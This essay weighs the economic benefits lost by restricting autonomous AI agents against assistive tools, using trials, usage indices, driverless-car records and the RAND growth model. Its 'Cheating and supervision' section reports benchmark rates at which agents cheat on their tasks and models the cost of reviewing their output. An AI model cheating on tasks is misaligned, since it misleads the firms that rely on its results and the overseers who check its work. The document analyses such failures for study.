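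Now suppose the grower can buy one of two forecasts. The first gives a 2% chance of frost on half the nights and 8% on the other half. The second gives 2% on 90 nights and 32% on ten. Both are honest, in that frost comes as often as they predict:

| Forecast | Brier score | Nights protected | Expected cost over 100 nights | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 0.0475 | 0 | $50,000 | $0 |
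| 2% or 8% | 0.0466 | 0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 2% or 32% | 0.0394 | 10 | $28,000 | $22,000 |
| Perfect | 0 | 5 | $5,000 | $45,000 |

The first forecast is more accurate than always answering 5%, but it is worthless to this grower because it never goes above 10%. The second is worth $22,000. A neighbour who could protect an orchard for $500 a night would act whenever the forecast exceeded 5%, and would find the first forecast useful. So the value of a better predictor depends on both its accuracy and the decisions people face.

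The forecast's value also depends on whether growers act in time. If a grower sleeps through three of ten alarms that go off at two in the morning, the forecast loses 30% of its value, an average of $2,200 per missed alarm. A switch that turned on the sprinklers whenever the forecast probability exceeded 10% would prevent that loss. The switch would act without approval, but it needs no intelligence and follows a rule the grower sets in advance.

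Farmers respond to forecasts when they trust them. Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran a trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, and gave some farmers a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they had expected planted less land, while those who learned that it would come earlier spent more on their crops. In 2025 the Indian government sent AI-based monsoon forecasts to about 38 million farmers. At that scale, a small improvement in each farmer's decisions could add up to a large benefit without an autonomous agent.

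### What human approval adds

A person's approval adds the most safety when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, and when the person has information the system lacks. Surgery and risky tests meet these conditions, as does much of primary care, where AI Consult receives only what the clinical officer types. The officer can also hear the patient's heart, notice that the patient is frightened and judge whether the family can afford the treatment.

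Requiring human approval mostly adds delay when decisions are small, frequent and urgent. Some insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes read a glucose sensor and adjust the dose every five minutes. In a 2019 trial by Sue Brown and colleagues, 112 people used such a pump and 56 used a pump and sensor without automatic control. The automatic system kept blood sugar in the target range for about 2.6 more hours a day. Asking patients to approve every adjustment would make the device useless at night, when they most need it. A strict approval rule would therefore rule out the pump, but a limit on open-ended autonomy would allow it because it is a narrow agent with fixed limits on the dose.

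Evidence is missing for many decisions between these cases, such as adjusting the dose of a blood-pressure drug or ordering a routine scan. MASAI compared radiologists with and without AI, and the Penda trial did the same for clinical officers. Microsoft compared AI alone with physicians alone, but only in simulation. None of these studies tested the same system on real patients with and without human approval, the comparison needed to measure how much medical benefit is lost by restricting agents.

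A hospital could make that comparison with decisions that are easy to reverse. It might randomly assign patients with stable high blood pressure to two groups. A doctor would approve every dose change in the first group, while in the second the system would make small changes within set limits and refer anything unusual to the doctor. Blood pressure responds within weeks, so the trial could measure whether requiring approval improved control or only slowed it down, without waiting to compare rates of heart attack. Detecting a difference in serious side effects would take far more patients because few would have them.

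## Delegation in everyday work and services

Most people who use AI want help with everyday tasks, such as writing an email, writing a program or answering a question. Companies now sell agents that take over longer jobs of the same kind. Usage records show how much of this work people hand over, and trials measure some of what they gain, but few studies separate the value of an agent from the value of a good assistant.

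### Asking and doing

The largest study of ChatGPT use when it appeared, by Aaron Chatterji, David Deming and colleagues (2025), covered 1.5 million conversations on consumer plans. Software sorted the messages by purpose. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the study, gives three categories:

- Asking (49% of messages) means seeking information or advice.
- Doing (40%) means requesting an output, such as a draft, a plan or a program.
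- Expressing (11%) is mostly personal reflection, exploration and play.

About 30% of ChatGPT use was for work. According to the United Nations University (UNU), 56% of work messages were for "doing", which implies that about 33% of non-work messages were too. The gap seems to have widened since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reported that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, where asking was still the largest category.

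Doing does not always involve delegating to an agent. Writing accounts for about 40% of work messages, and UNU notes that two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to change text the user has supplied. ChatGPT can edit an email in a single reply, and the user then decides whether to send it, so a rule requiring approval for actions would not affect this use. Asking can also involve an agent. A question about the best heat pump for a particular house might set off twenty minutes of web searches that nobody approves individually.

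Advice can also replace delegation to other people. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks that belong to another occupation. For example, a marketer can fix a website without waiting for a developer, even if ChatGPT only explains what to change.

### Automation and augmentation

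Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, divides conversations into *automation* and *augmentation*. In automation, the user hands over a task and contributes little. The user either gives a single instruction, such as to translate a document, or gives feedback on the results, such as by asking for a more casual version of an email Claude has edited. In augmentation, the user and Claude work together. They may take turns improving a piece of work, or Claude may check the user's work or help the user learn something.

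In the September 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic classed 77% of business uses as automation, compared with about 50% of chats. The business figure covers companies whose own software calls Claude through a programming interface (API). Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in data from November 2025, in *The Anthropic Economic Index Report*. Augmentation's share of chats barely changed between November 2025 (52%) and February 2026 (53%), according to PPC Land.

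These categories describe how much the user contributes, while agency concerns what the system does between contributions, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Claude translates a document in one reply | Claude builds and tests an app from one instruction |
| Augmentation | Claude explains a statistical method to a student | A programmer repeatedly redirects Claude as it edits and runs code |

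A company that uses software to send Claude 10,000 invoices and request the total on each would add 10,000 automated uses to the index without using an agent. The 77% figure therefore doesn't measure how much business use would disappear if agents were restricted.

Using agents more can lower measured automation. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had grown to a large share of API traffic, but the share of that traffic classified as automation had dropped sharply. Anthropic says Claude Code splits a job into many smaller calls, which the index labels as separate tasks. PPC Land attributes the drop to this kind of change in classification.

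The June 2026 edition comes closer to measuring delegation. Anthropic rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office tasks. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people left more decisions to Claude on the same kinds of work, and the rest because they used Claude Code for different work. For example, the median chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session that did so took one prompt. People can evidently get a blog post either way, but the index does not record which posts were better or how long the writers spent on them.

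People tend to stay involved when they use AI for their most valuable work. Anthropic compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, but users took 1.53 times as many turns. In the February data, people who had used Claude for at least six months gave fewer one-off instructions than newer users, and their conversations succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after adjusting for the task and other factors. Some of this gap may exist because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

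### A few heavy users of agents

A 2026 study by OpenAI and researchers at three American universities compared ChatGPT with Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, gives figures for three groups. The last column counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces:

| Group | Share using Codex | Codex share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
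| Individual users | Under 1% in 28 days | 16.5% |
| Users in other organizations | 17.3% in 28 days | 63.3% |
| OpenAI employees | Nearly all, every week | 99.8% |

If both figures for individuals describe the same population, fewer than 1% of users generated about a sixth of the output, and Codex wrote at least roughly 20 times as much for its average user as ChatGPT did for its. Agents therefore already produce an important share of the output, even though few people use them.

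Token volume is also a poor measure of benefit. Virtualization Review (2026) points out that tokens are not the same as completed work, better work or economic value. An agent that writes ten versions of a program and discards nine produces far more text than one that gets it right the first time.

Counting requests has the opposite fault, because it gives a recipe the same weight as a week of programming. NeuronFeed reports that a quarter of individual Codex users had asked for a task that would take a person more than eight hours. If 99 out of 100 requests save five minutes each and one saves eight hours, that one request provides 49% of the time saved. A few delegated tasks could therefore account for a large share of the benefit, but confirming this would require measuring the time they actually saved.

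### Trials of assistants and agents

Assistants that only make suggestions can produce substantial gains. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks and let half of them use ChatGPT, which cut the time taken by 40% and raised quality by 18%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gradually introduced software that suggested replies. Workers with the software, who could ignore its suggestions, resolved 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

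The evidence on programmers is less settled. In an early 2025 trial, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. According to Willison, they took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with 57 developers and newer tools, including coding agents. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time needed by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

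METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. For example, a developer might have eight two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 10%, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI shortens to two hours each. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer withheld the two long tasks, the trial would record a saving of 10%.

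Time saved can overstate the benefit of using AI. Suppose a task would take a developer 20 hours without AI but is worth only five hours of their time, so they wouldn't otherwise do it. If AI reduces the work to two hours, the developer gains three hours' worth of value, not 18. This may help explain the results of a survey by METR (2026), in which the median respondent said AI had tripled their speed but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that people had overestimated such gains before.

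METR's trials compared working with AI to working without it. Suproteem Sarkar (2025), an economist at the University of Chicago, came closer to comparing agents with assistants by studying organizations that already used the code editor Cursor when its agent became the default. They then merged 39% more changes into their software, relative to the trend among organizations that did not use Cursor. Since they already had AI suggestions, much of the increase probably came from the agent. However, the study counted code changes and did not measure how useful they were.

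Outside programming, delegation has sometimes done worse than assistance. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Zora Zhiruo Wang and colleagues (2025) observed people doing computer tasks from several occupations. Those who used AI to help with parts of their usual routine worked about 24% faster, while those who had AI do the work for them were about 18% slower because they spent so long checking and repairing its output. The participants chose how to use AI. The tools of 2025 were also much weaker than today's, so the gap may have closed or reversed. In Zhu and colleagues' bargaining game, where the same people tried both arrangements with one model, delegation did slightly better.

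### When action is the benefit

Cars have offered both advice and action for years, which makes the two easier to compare. Jessica Cicchino (2017) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared American cars with and without two safety systems. A system that only warned the driver reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 20%, while one that also braked automatically reduced them by 56%. The warning alone therefore provided a little over a third of the benefit, presumably because some drivers reacted too late or not at all.

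A driverless car makes every decision on the journey, while automatic braking takes over for only a second or two. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human driver up to June 2026, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week.

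Adding more automatic protection to cars that people drive might provide some of this safety. But a blind passenger who wants to travel alone needs a car that drives itself. Driverless cars also save labour. If the average ride lasts 20 minutes, half a million rides a week involve about 167,000 hours of driving, the work of some 4,200 full-time drivers even without counting the time between rides. Passengers save no time compared with an ordinary taxi, so the company benefits first from the saved labour, and passengers benefit only if fares fall or more cars become available.

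The service also shows what happens when an agent fails. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix. The cars kept running on city streets, so riders lost freeway trips but kept most of the service. Regulators can restrict a driverless car this narrowly because they can specify in advance where it may go.

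### Cheating and supervision

Office work rarely has boundaries as clear as a freeway's, and an agent's failures there can be harder to notice. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company published in December 2026, includes tests of how often agents cheat on their tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

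These scenarios are not a random sample of office work, so the rates may be quite different there. They can still illustrate how much failures might reduce the benefit. Suppose an agent saves a firm $50 of labour per task, but a cheated result that nobody notices does $500 of damage. The firm can also pay someone $15 to review each result. The reviewer catches four-fifths of the cheating, and the firm then does those tasks itself, which cancels the saving:

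| Rate of cheating | Net gain per task without review | Net gain per task with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $46 | $34 |
| 4.1% | $30 | $29 |
| 8.0% | $10 | $24 |
| 62.8% | −$264 | −$53 |

Review costs more than it saves for the most honest agent, makes almost no difference at a rate of 4.1%, and more than doubles the gain at 8%. At the highest rate, the firm should not use the agent at all. The value of delegation depends heavily on which agent the firm chooses, so a single figure for all agents would be misleading. An assistant also makes mistakes, so a comparison should deduct only the additional failures that delegation causes.

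Supervision also takes time at firms that use agents heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, but even those in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions that employees spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

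If agents never had to wait, those sessions could finish up to five times as fast. Employees can do other work in the meantime, often supervising another agent, so the waiting does not waste 80% of their labour. No law requires Anthropic's employees to approve as much as they do. Their attention is already scarce, so a rule requiring them to approve every step would quickly reduce what they could get done.

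### Why firms adopt agents slowly

Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, expects agents to affect the economy far less at first than they could in principle. He argues in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025) that a worker can try out a chatbot alone, but that to get the most from an agent, a firm may have to change who approves purchases, how departments share information and what its managers know how to do.

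Bryan ranks the obstacles to delegation from easiest to hardest. People must be able to explain the task to the agent, and the agent must actually try to do it. It must then succeed while dealing with other people and agents with their own aims. It also needs information and help from others. Finally, partners, customers and regulators must allow it to act. Better AI mainly removes the first two obstacles.

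A carmaker might want an agent to negotiate for parts. The agent would have to learn what the rest of the company is planning, but some employees may hide how much a new part would help because the choice affects their careers. The agent might then agree to a 20,000-page contract covering more contingencies than anyone could follow. Bryan asks whether a person who has to sign it should be liable for terms that nobody can fully read.

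He compares the delay to the slow spread of electricity and engines on farms. A farmer in 1885 could foresee electric light in the kitchen and a faster trip to market. Tractors and electric pumps later mattered much more, but they required new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos, mechanics and rural power lines. Thirty years later, most farmers still lacked many of these benefits.

Interviews with Anthropic's customers support part of this account. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces. AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech account of the nearly 300 uses in the report, adds that tools that fitted into existing routines mostly brought almost no benefit. Yet the customer-support software that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond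 studied fitted into an existing routine and raised output by 15%, so reorganization isn't always necessary. The interviews also covered only firms that had chosen to buy Claude.

Bryan's argument implies that the annual loss from restricting agents would grow over time. If firms need ten years to reorganize around agents, a ban would remove only the benefits they would have gained by then in its first year. The loss would increase in later years because, without the ban, more firms would have finished reorganizing. A temporary ban could also delay the reorganization itself, unless firms used the time to prepare for agents.

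### Popularity, revenue and social value

The fastest-growing uses of AI are not always the most beneficial to society. Anthropic found that sales outreach, including drafting cold emails, and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic between November 2025 and February 2026. In both, a firm can profit at other people's expense. If 1,000 emails bring a firm $20 of profit, but each recipient spends five seconds deleting one, the recipients lose 83 minutes in total, worth about $28 at $20 an hour. Anthropic's revenue would rise even though the recipients lost more than the firm gained.

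Revenue can also understate the benefits of AI, since it leaves out the large consumer surplus from AI tools. Workers may also keep some of the benefit. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's interviews, describes an executive whose staff were reluctant to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. Those hours are a real gain, but they would not appear in the firm's output or its spending on AI.

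Some apparent time savings only move work to someone else. According to Huxiu, heavy users sent colleagues seven-page instructions written by AI, or used Claude to email the whole company. The sender spent seconds, while each reader might need more than ten minutes to work out what the message meant. This can happen as easily with an assistant as with an agent, so adding up the time that individual users say they save will exaggerate the value of both tools.

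### How far delegation could spread

Present use is a weak guide to how much people will eventually delegate, because the tools and habits are new. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that the share of active users at organizations outside OpenAI who use Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to around 17% by June 2026. OpenAI's own employees may show where use is heading, since cost, access and training hardly limit them. But they write a lot of software and work for the company that makes Codex, so other firms may never reach OpenAI's 99.8%.

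Models could also do much more than people use them for. Anthropic cites an estimate that language models could help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs, far more than the share it observes people doing with Claude. In the survey that accompanied its June 2026 report, nearly six in ten respondents expected that within a year AI could do a larger share of their work by itself, and over a third expected that it could do most or nearly all of it. The respondents were regular Claude users, and about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

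Other evidence suggests that people will remain involved for some time. In January 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that Claude tended to struggle most with the most complex tasks people gave it (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*). In July, Fortune (2026) reported his finding that Claude did not handle all the tasks in any occupation. Neither observation establishes a lasting limit, because the models have improved since and an occupation can change a lot before AI does every task in it.

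People may also want to keep some tasks however good agents become. Just over half of the respondents in Anthropic's survey hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, and over half hoped to work with it on things they found meaningful. Outside work, the benefit sometimes comes from doing the task oneself. Someone learning Spanish might gladly have an agent find a teacher, but they wouldn't learn any Spanish if the agent did the exercises.

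## Estimates of the forgone benefit

Nobody can observe an economy with billions of capable agents, so economists use models to estimate the benefits lost by restricting them. The most direct estimate comes from RAND, an American policy research organization. Its *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", where it can also replace them. On average, output in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large in Agent World. That result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about what tools and agents can do.

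### How the RAND model works

In Tool World, people do all the work of producing goods and services:

*Y* = *K*^α (*A* × *L*)^(1−α)

*Y* is output (GDP), *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is the number of human workers, and *A* is the level of technology. Sytsma sets α at 0.35, so a 1% increase in capital raises output by about 0.35%, and a 1% increase in workers or technology raises it by about 0.65%.

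Agent World adds AI workers to the human ones:

*Y* = *K*^α (*A* × (*L* + ω*N*))^(1−α)

*N* is the number of agents, and ω is the number of human workers each agent can replace, from 1 to 10. If there are as many agents as workers and each replaces one person, the labour supply doubles and output rises by 57% (2^0.65 = 1.57) with the same capital and technology. If each agent replaces five people, output is 3.2 times its original level.

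The number of agents depends on the stock of computing hardware and on how many agents each unit of hardware can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of GDP on hardware each year, and the price of hardware falls by 15% a year. Starting between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents each unit can run, which represents agents helping to create more agents. By 2045, hardware costs about 4% of what it did in 2025, and each unit runs between 1.4 and 26 times as many agents as at the start, depending on how strongly falling prices increase that number.

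In both worlds, technology improves through research:

annual increase in *A* = λ × *R*^β × *A*^φ

*R* is research effort, measured in human researchers. Sytsma sets β at 1, so twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and chooses λ so that technology initially grows by 0.9% a year. The exponent φ starts at 0.45, which makes further growth harder as knowledge accumulates. If *A* doubles while *R* stays the same, *A*'s growth rate falls by about a third. Sytsma writes that a higher φ makes ideas harder to find, which is the opposite of its effect in the printed equation, but at 0.45 the two readings give similar slowdowns.

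Research effort is the other main difference between the two worlds. AI tools make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, AI systems also work as researchers, each doing the work of 1 to 20 people, although one passage of the report gives the upper limit as 10.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045. Each one drew a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculated both worlds from the same starting point:

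| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean 2045 output (no AI = 1) | Mean 2045 output (Tool World = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | – |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

The growth rates suggest a much smaller gap than the last column does. An economy that grows by 5.8% a year for 20 years ends up only 2.1 times as large as one that grows by 2.0%. At the median rates, the ratio is about 1.65.

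The average is higher because compounding makes the fastest-growing economies far larger than the rest. If Agent World ended up 1.65 times as large in nine out of ten simulations, it would have to be 21 times as large in the tenth to bring the average to 3.55. That would require growth of almost 19% a year for two decades. In some of Sytsma's simulations, Agent World is several orders of magnitude larger. A typical simulation therefore gives a gain of about 65%, and a few extreme ones raise the headline figure. The report describes the difference as "three times" in some places and "nearly four times" in others.

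In the model, tools provide on average about 1% of the extra output that AI with agents provides in 2045, or about 6% when calculated from the median growth rates. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that most benefits can be captured without agents.

Tool World grew faster than Agent World in about 2% of the simulations, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. This happened when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. The equations also leave out any help that human researchers in Agent World would get from AI tools, which makes this result more likely.

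Sytsma then tested which assumptions best predicted the gap. The most important was the number of agents that a unit of hardware can run, followed by spending on hardware and the productivity of research agents. The number of agents per unit is also one of the least certain numbers in the model. Its range spans a factor of 1,000, and Sytsma calls it "highly speculative".

### How little the tools can do

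Tools affect output in the model only by helping researchers, and don't directly make nurses, accountants or programmers more productive. If they made every worker 15% more productive, as the software in Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study did for customer-support workers, output would rise 9.5% under Sytsma's production function before any new investment. That is about three times the gain from AI in Tool World by 2045.

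A plausible increase in the assumed productivity gain from tools could raise the share of benefits captured without autonomous agents from about 6% to well over half. The median growth rates imply that Agent World's output in 2045 is about 72% above that of an economy without AI. Tools that made every worker 60% more productive would raise output by 36%, half as much. If they doubled productivity, output would rise by 57%, almost four-fifths as much. These figures somewhat overstate the tools' share, because people in Agent World could use them too.

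The assumption about research matters as well. Sytsma takes *A* as the measure of total factor productivity (TFP), and its initial growth rate is proportional to research effort. If unaided researchers would produce growth of 0.9% in the first year, better tools have the following effects:

| Researchers' productivity with tools | TFP growth in the first year | Extra GDP growth in the first year |
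|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0.99% | 0.06 points |
| 1.9 times | 1.71% | 0.5 points |
| 5 times | 4.5% | 2.3 points |
| 7.5 times | 6.75% | 3.8 points |
| 10 times | 9% | 5.3 points |

In the first year, tools that made researchers 7.5 times as productive would match Agent World's average growth advantage without agents. The effect would later weaken as ideas became harder to find, although new investment would partly offset this.

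By Amdahl's law, such tools would have to eliminate at least 87% of the time research takes. Benjamin Jones (2025) uses similar reasoning to compare fields. In his model, AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow the work. A 7.5-fold gain is much easier to imagine in mathematics than in a laboratory where researchers have to wait for cells to grow. Sytsma's lower range is based on studies, all from before the mathematical results of 2026, in which AI tools raised productivity by 14% to 60%.

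### How much the agents can do

Sytsma made Agent World optimistic to get an upper bound. In the model, agents are safe and can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work. Nobody is unemployed for long, no political backlash slows adoption, and there is no limit on the electricity supply. Everything agents produce also counts as a benefit to people, whoever owns the agents.

The assumption that agents can perfectly replace workers is especially important. Suppose that building a house takes ten hours of design and ten of physical labour, and agents do all the design. If agents can also do the physical work, only the supply of agents, materials and sites limits how many houses a builder can add. If they cannot, the same workforce can build at most twice as many houses. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much slower if people and agents needed each other in this way.

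The results also seem to weaken the case for limited autonomy. Growth accelerates sharply only in simulations where agents make up more than 90% of researchers. By 2045, annual growth in those simulations is at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World. The advantage is small where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, so Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefit.

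This does not follow for a legal limit on what agents may do. In the simulations, agents are a small share of researchers when the economy can run few of them, so few are available for ordinary work too. No run represents a country where billions of agents keep accounts, drive and answer customers within fixed bounds while people still direct research. The production function implies that such a country could still become very rich, because adding agents to the ordinary workforce raises output even if research does not speed up.

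### Other comparisons of agents and advice

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, reach the same ranking as Sytsma from a theory of how firms organize work. In their model, people attempt tasks and ask someone more knowledgeable when they cannot solve one. Autonomous AI can attempt tasks itself or give advice, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. Output is always higher with autonomous AI than with non-autonomous AI.

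In a simplified example, 100 people attempt one task each per day and complete 40 between them, because the other tasks are too hard. An AI adviser that can solve 85% of the tasks raises the total to 85. More computing power can't raise the total above 100, because only people can start a task. If the same AI can work alone and there is enough hardware for 1,000 copies, they complete 850 tasks per day, whereas a ban on autonomy leaves most of that hardware idle.

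In the model, the size of the loss depends on how much computing power exists, so there is no general figure for it. The loss would fall on the most knowledgeable workers, who earn more when autonomous AI can take over their routine work, whereas the least knowledgeable benefit from AI that can only advise, because it helps them with difficult problems without competing for their work. Restricting autonomy could therefore reduce total output and still benefit many of the lowest-paid people.

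*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* reaches a similar conclusion about growth. In its "AI as a tool" scenario (2026), AI raises output, but the supply of human thinking limits the gain. Once human thinking is no longer essential, growth probably accelerates until physical capital limits it.

In a review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate even without faster research, while automating research alone might not. This supports Erdil and Barnett's view that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work. It also suggests that very good research tools alone would not produce the fastest growth seen in Sytsma's simulations.

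### Estimates for AI as a whole

Most other estimates compare an economy with AI to one without it, so they count the benefits of tools and agents together. According to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Aghion and Bunel disputed some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points. After ten years, TFP would be about 1% higher at Acemoglu's rate and 7% higher at theirs. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) lists another estimate, from a global model, that AI raises annual growth by 1.4 or 1.7 points.

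If one of these estimates of AI's total benefit is right, the loss from restricting agents cannot exceed it over the period it covers, because agents provide at most all of that benefit. Under Acemoglu's estimate, the loss over a decade would be small even if tools were worthless. But his estimate predates most commercial agents and may have little bearing on the capabilities of late 2026.

Models of much more capable AI give far larger numbers. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) links investment in computing power to the share of tasks that AI can perform, and in some scenarios growth is well above 10% a year. Korinek and Suh (2024) model a transition to AI that can do all human work. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that wages in Korinek and Suh's scenarios can rise, stagnate or collapse. Both models concern AI that does the work itself, so their fastest scenarios are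 more relevant to agents than to AI that only gives advice. Neither model includes a scenario with the best AI that a restriction would allow, so they don't provide an estimate of the forgone benefit.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that concentrates on AI that improves AI. It has two feedback loops: better technology speeds up further research, and higher output pays for more of it. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or growth without limit, within six years. Fully automated software research almost certainly involves agents, or scaffolds that do the same job. If this simulation is right, restricting agents would forgo an enormous amount of output within a decade, possibly more than Sytsma's average.

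Jones and Tonetti expect much slower change, because the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest. In the March 2026 version of their paper, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to these "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* illustrates the idea with computers. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

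Jones and Tonetti's historical analysis comes closest to testing an agent restriction. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped transferring new tasks from people to machines in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been lost. An agent restriction would be less severe, because ordinary software and industrial machines could still take over new tasks. But the calculation suggests that the loss from keeping tasks with people can become very large over several decades, even if it is hard to notice at first.

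| Source | Main finding | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma | 3.8 points more growth a year on average, 2.6 at the median | Agents and tools |
| Ide and Talamàs | Higher output, size not estimated | Autonomous AI and advice |
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year | AI and no AI |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year | AI and no AI |
| Davidson and colleagues | Explosive growth within six years | Automated and human software research |
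| Jones and Tonetti | 2.5% growth by 2075, or an explosion around 2060 | Slower and faster automation |

### What the gain is worth after allowing for risk

Sytsma also calculates how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for its lower output. The calculation adds up each economy's output from 2025 to 2045 and discounts later years by 8% a year, so a dollar of output in 2045 counts for 21 cents.

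It then allows for the uncertainty across simulations. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly extra output loses value as people become richer. At zero, twice as much output is twice as good, and at higher values each further gain matters less. For each γ, Sytsma finds the guaranteed amount of output that would be as good as the uncertain range of outcomes, and compares the two worlds:

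| Risk aversion (γ) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase Tool World needs to match Agent World | 23% | 21% | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| Equivalent in years of 2025 GDP | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

A restriction would therefore be worthwhile if its safety benefits exceeded a threshold of between 1.2 and 2.8 years of 2025 GDP. The threshold falls as risk aversion rises, because much of Agent World's advantage comes from a few simulations with very large gains, which a cautious person values less. These figures exclude everything after 2045. When Sytsma lets the growth advantage continue, the range rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP.

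The same figures imply how large a risk of catastrophe would cancel the gain. With γ at 0.5, the value of output is proportional to its square root. Agent World is worth 1.23 times as much guaranteed output as Tool World, so its expected value on this scale is √1.23, or 1.109 times as high. Suppose agents also bring a probability *p* of losing all output for the whole period, while tools bring no such risk. Losing everything has a value of zero, so the two worlds are equally good when:

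(1 − *p*) × √1.23 = 1

This gives *p* = 9.8%, so a roughly one-in-ten chance of losing everything would cancel the benefit of agents up to 2045.

With γ at 1, the value of output is its logarithm, and no such chance is acceptable. The logarithm falls without limit as output approaches zero, so the loss of all output is infinitely bad. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite gain. The same happens at every higher γ. Less complete losses give more informative thresholds:

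| Share of output lost | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 34% | 28% | 18% |
| 99% | 11% | 4% | 0.2% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 0% |

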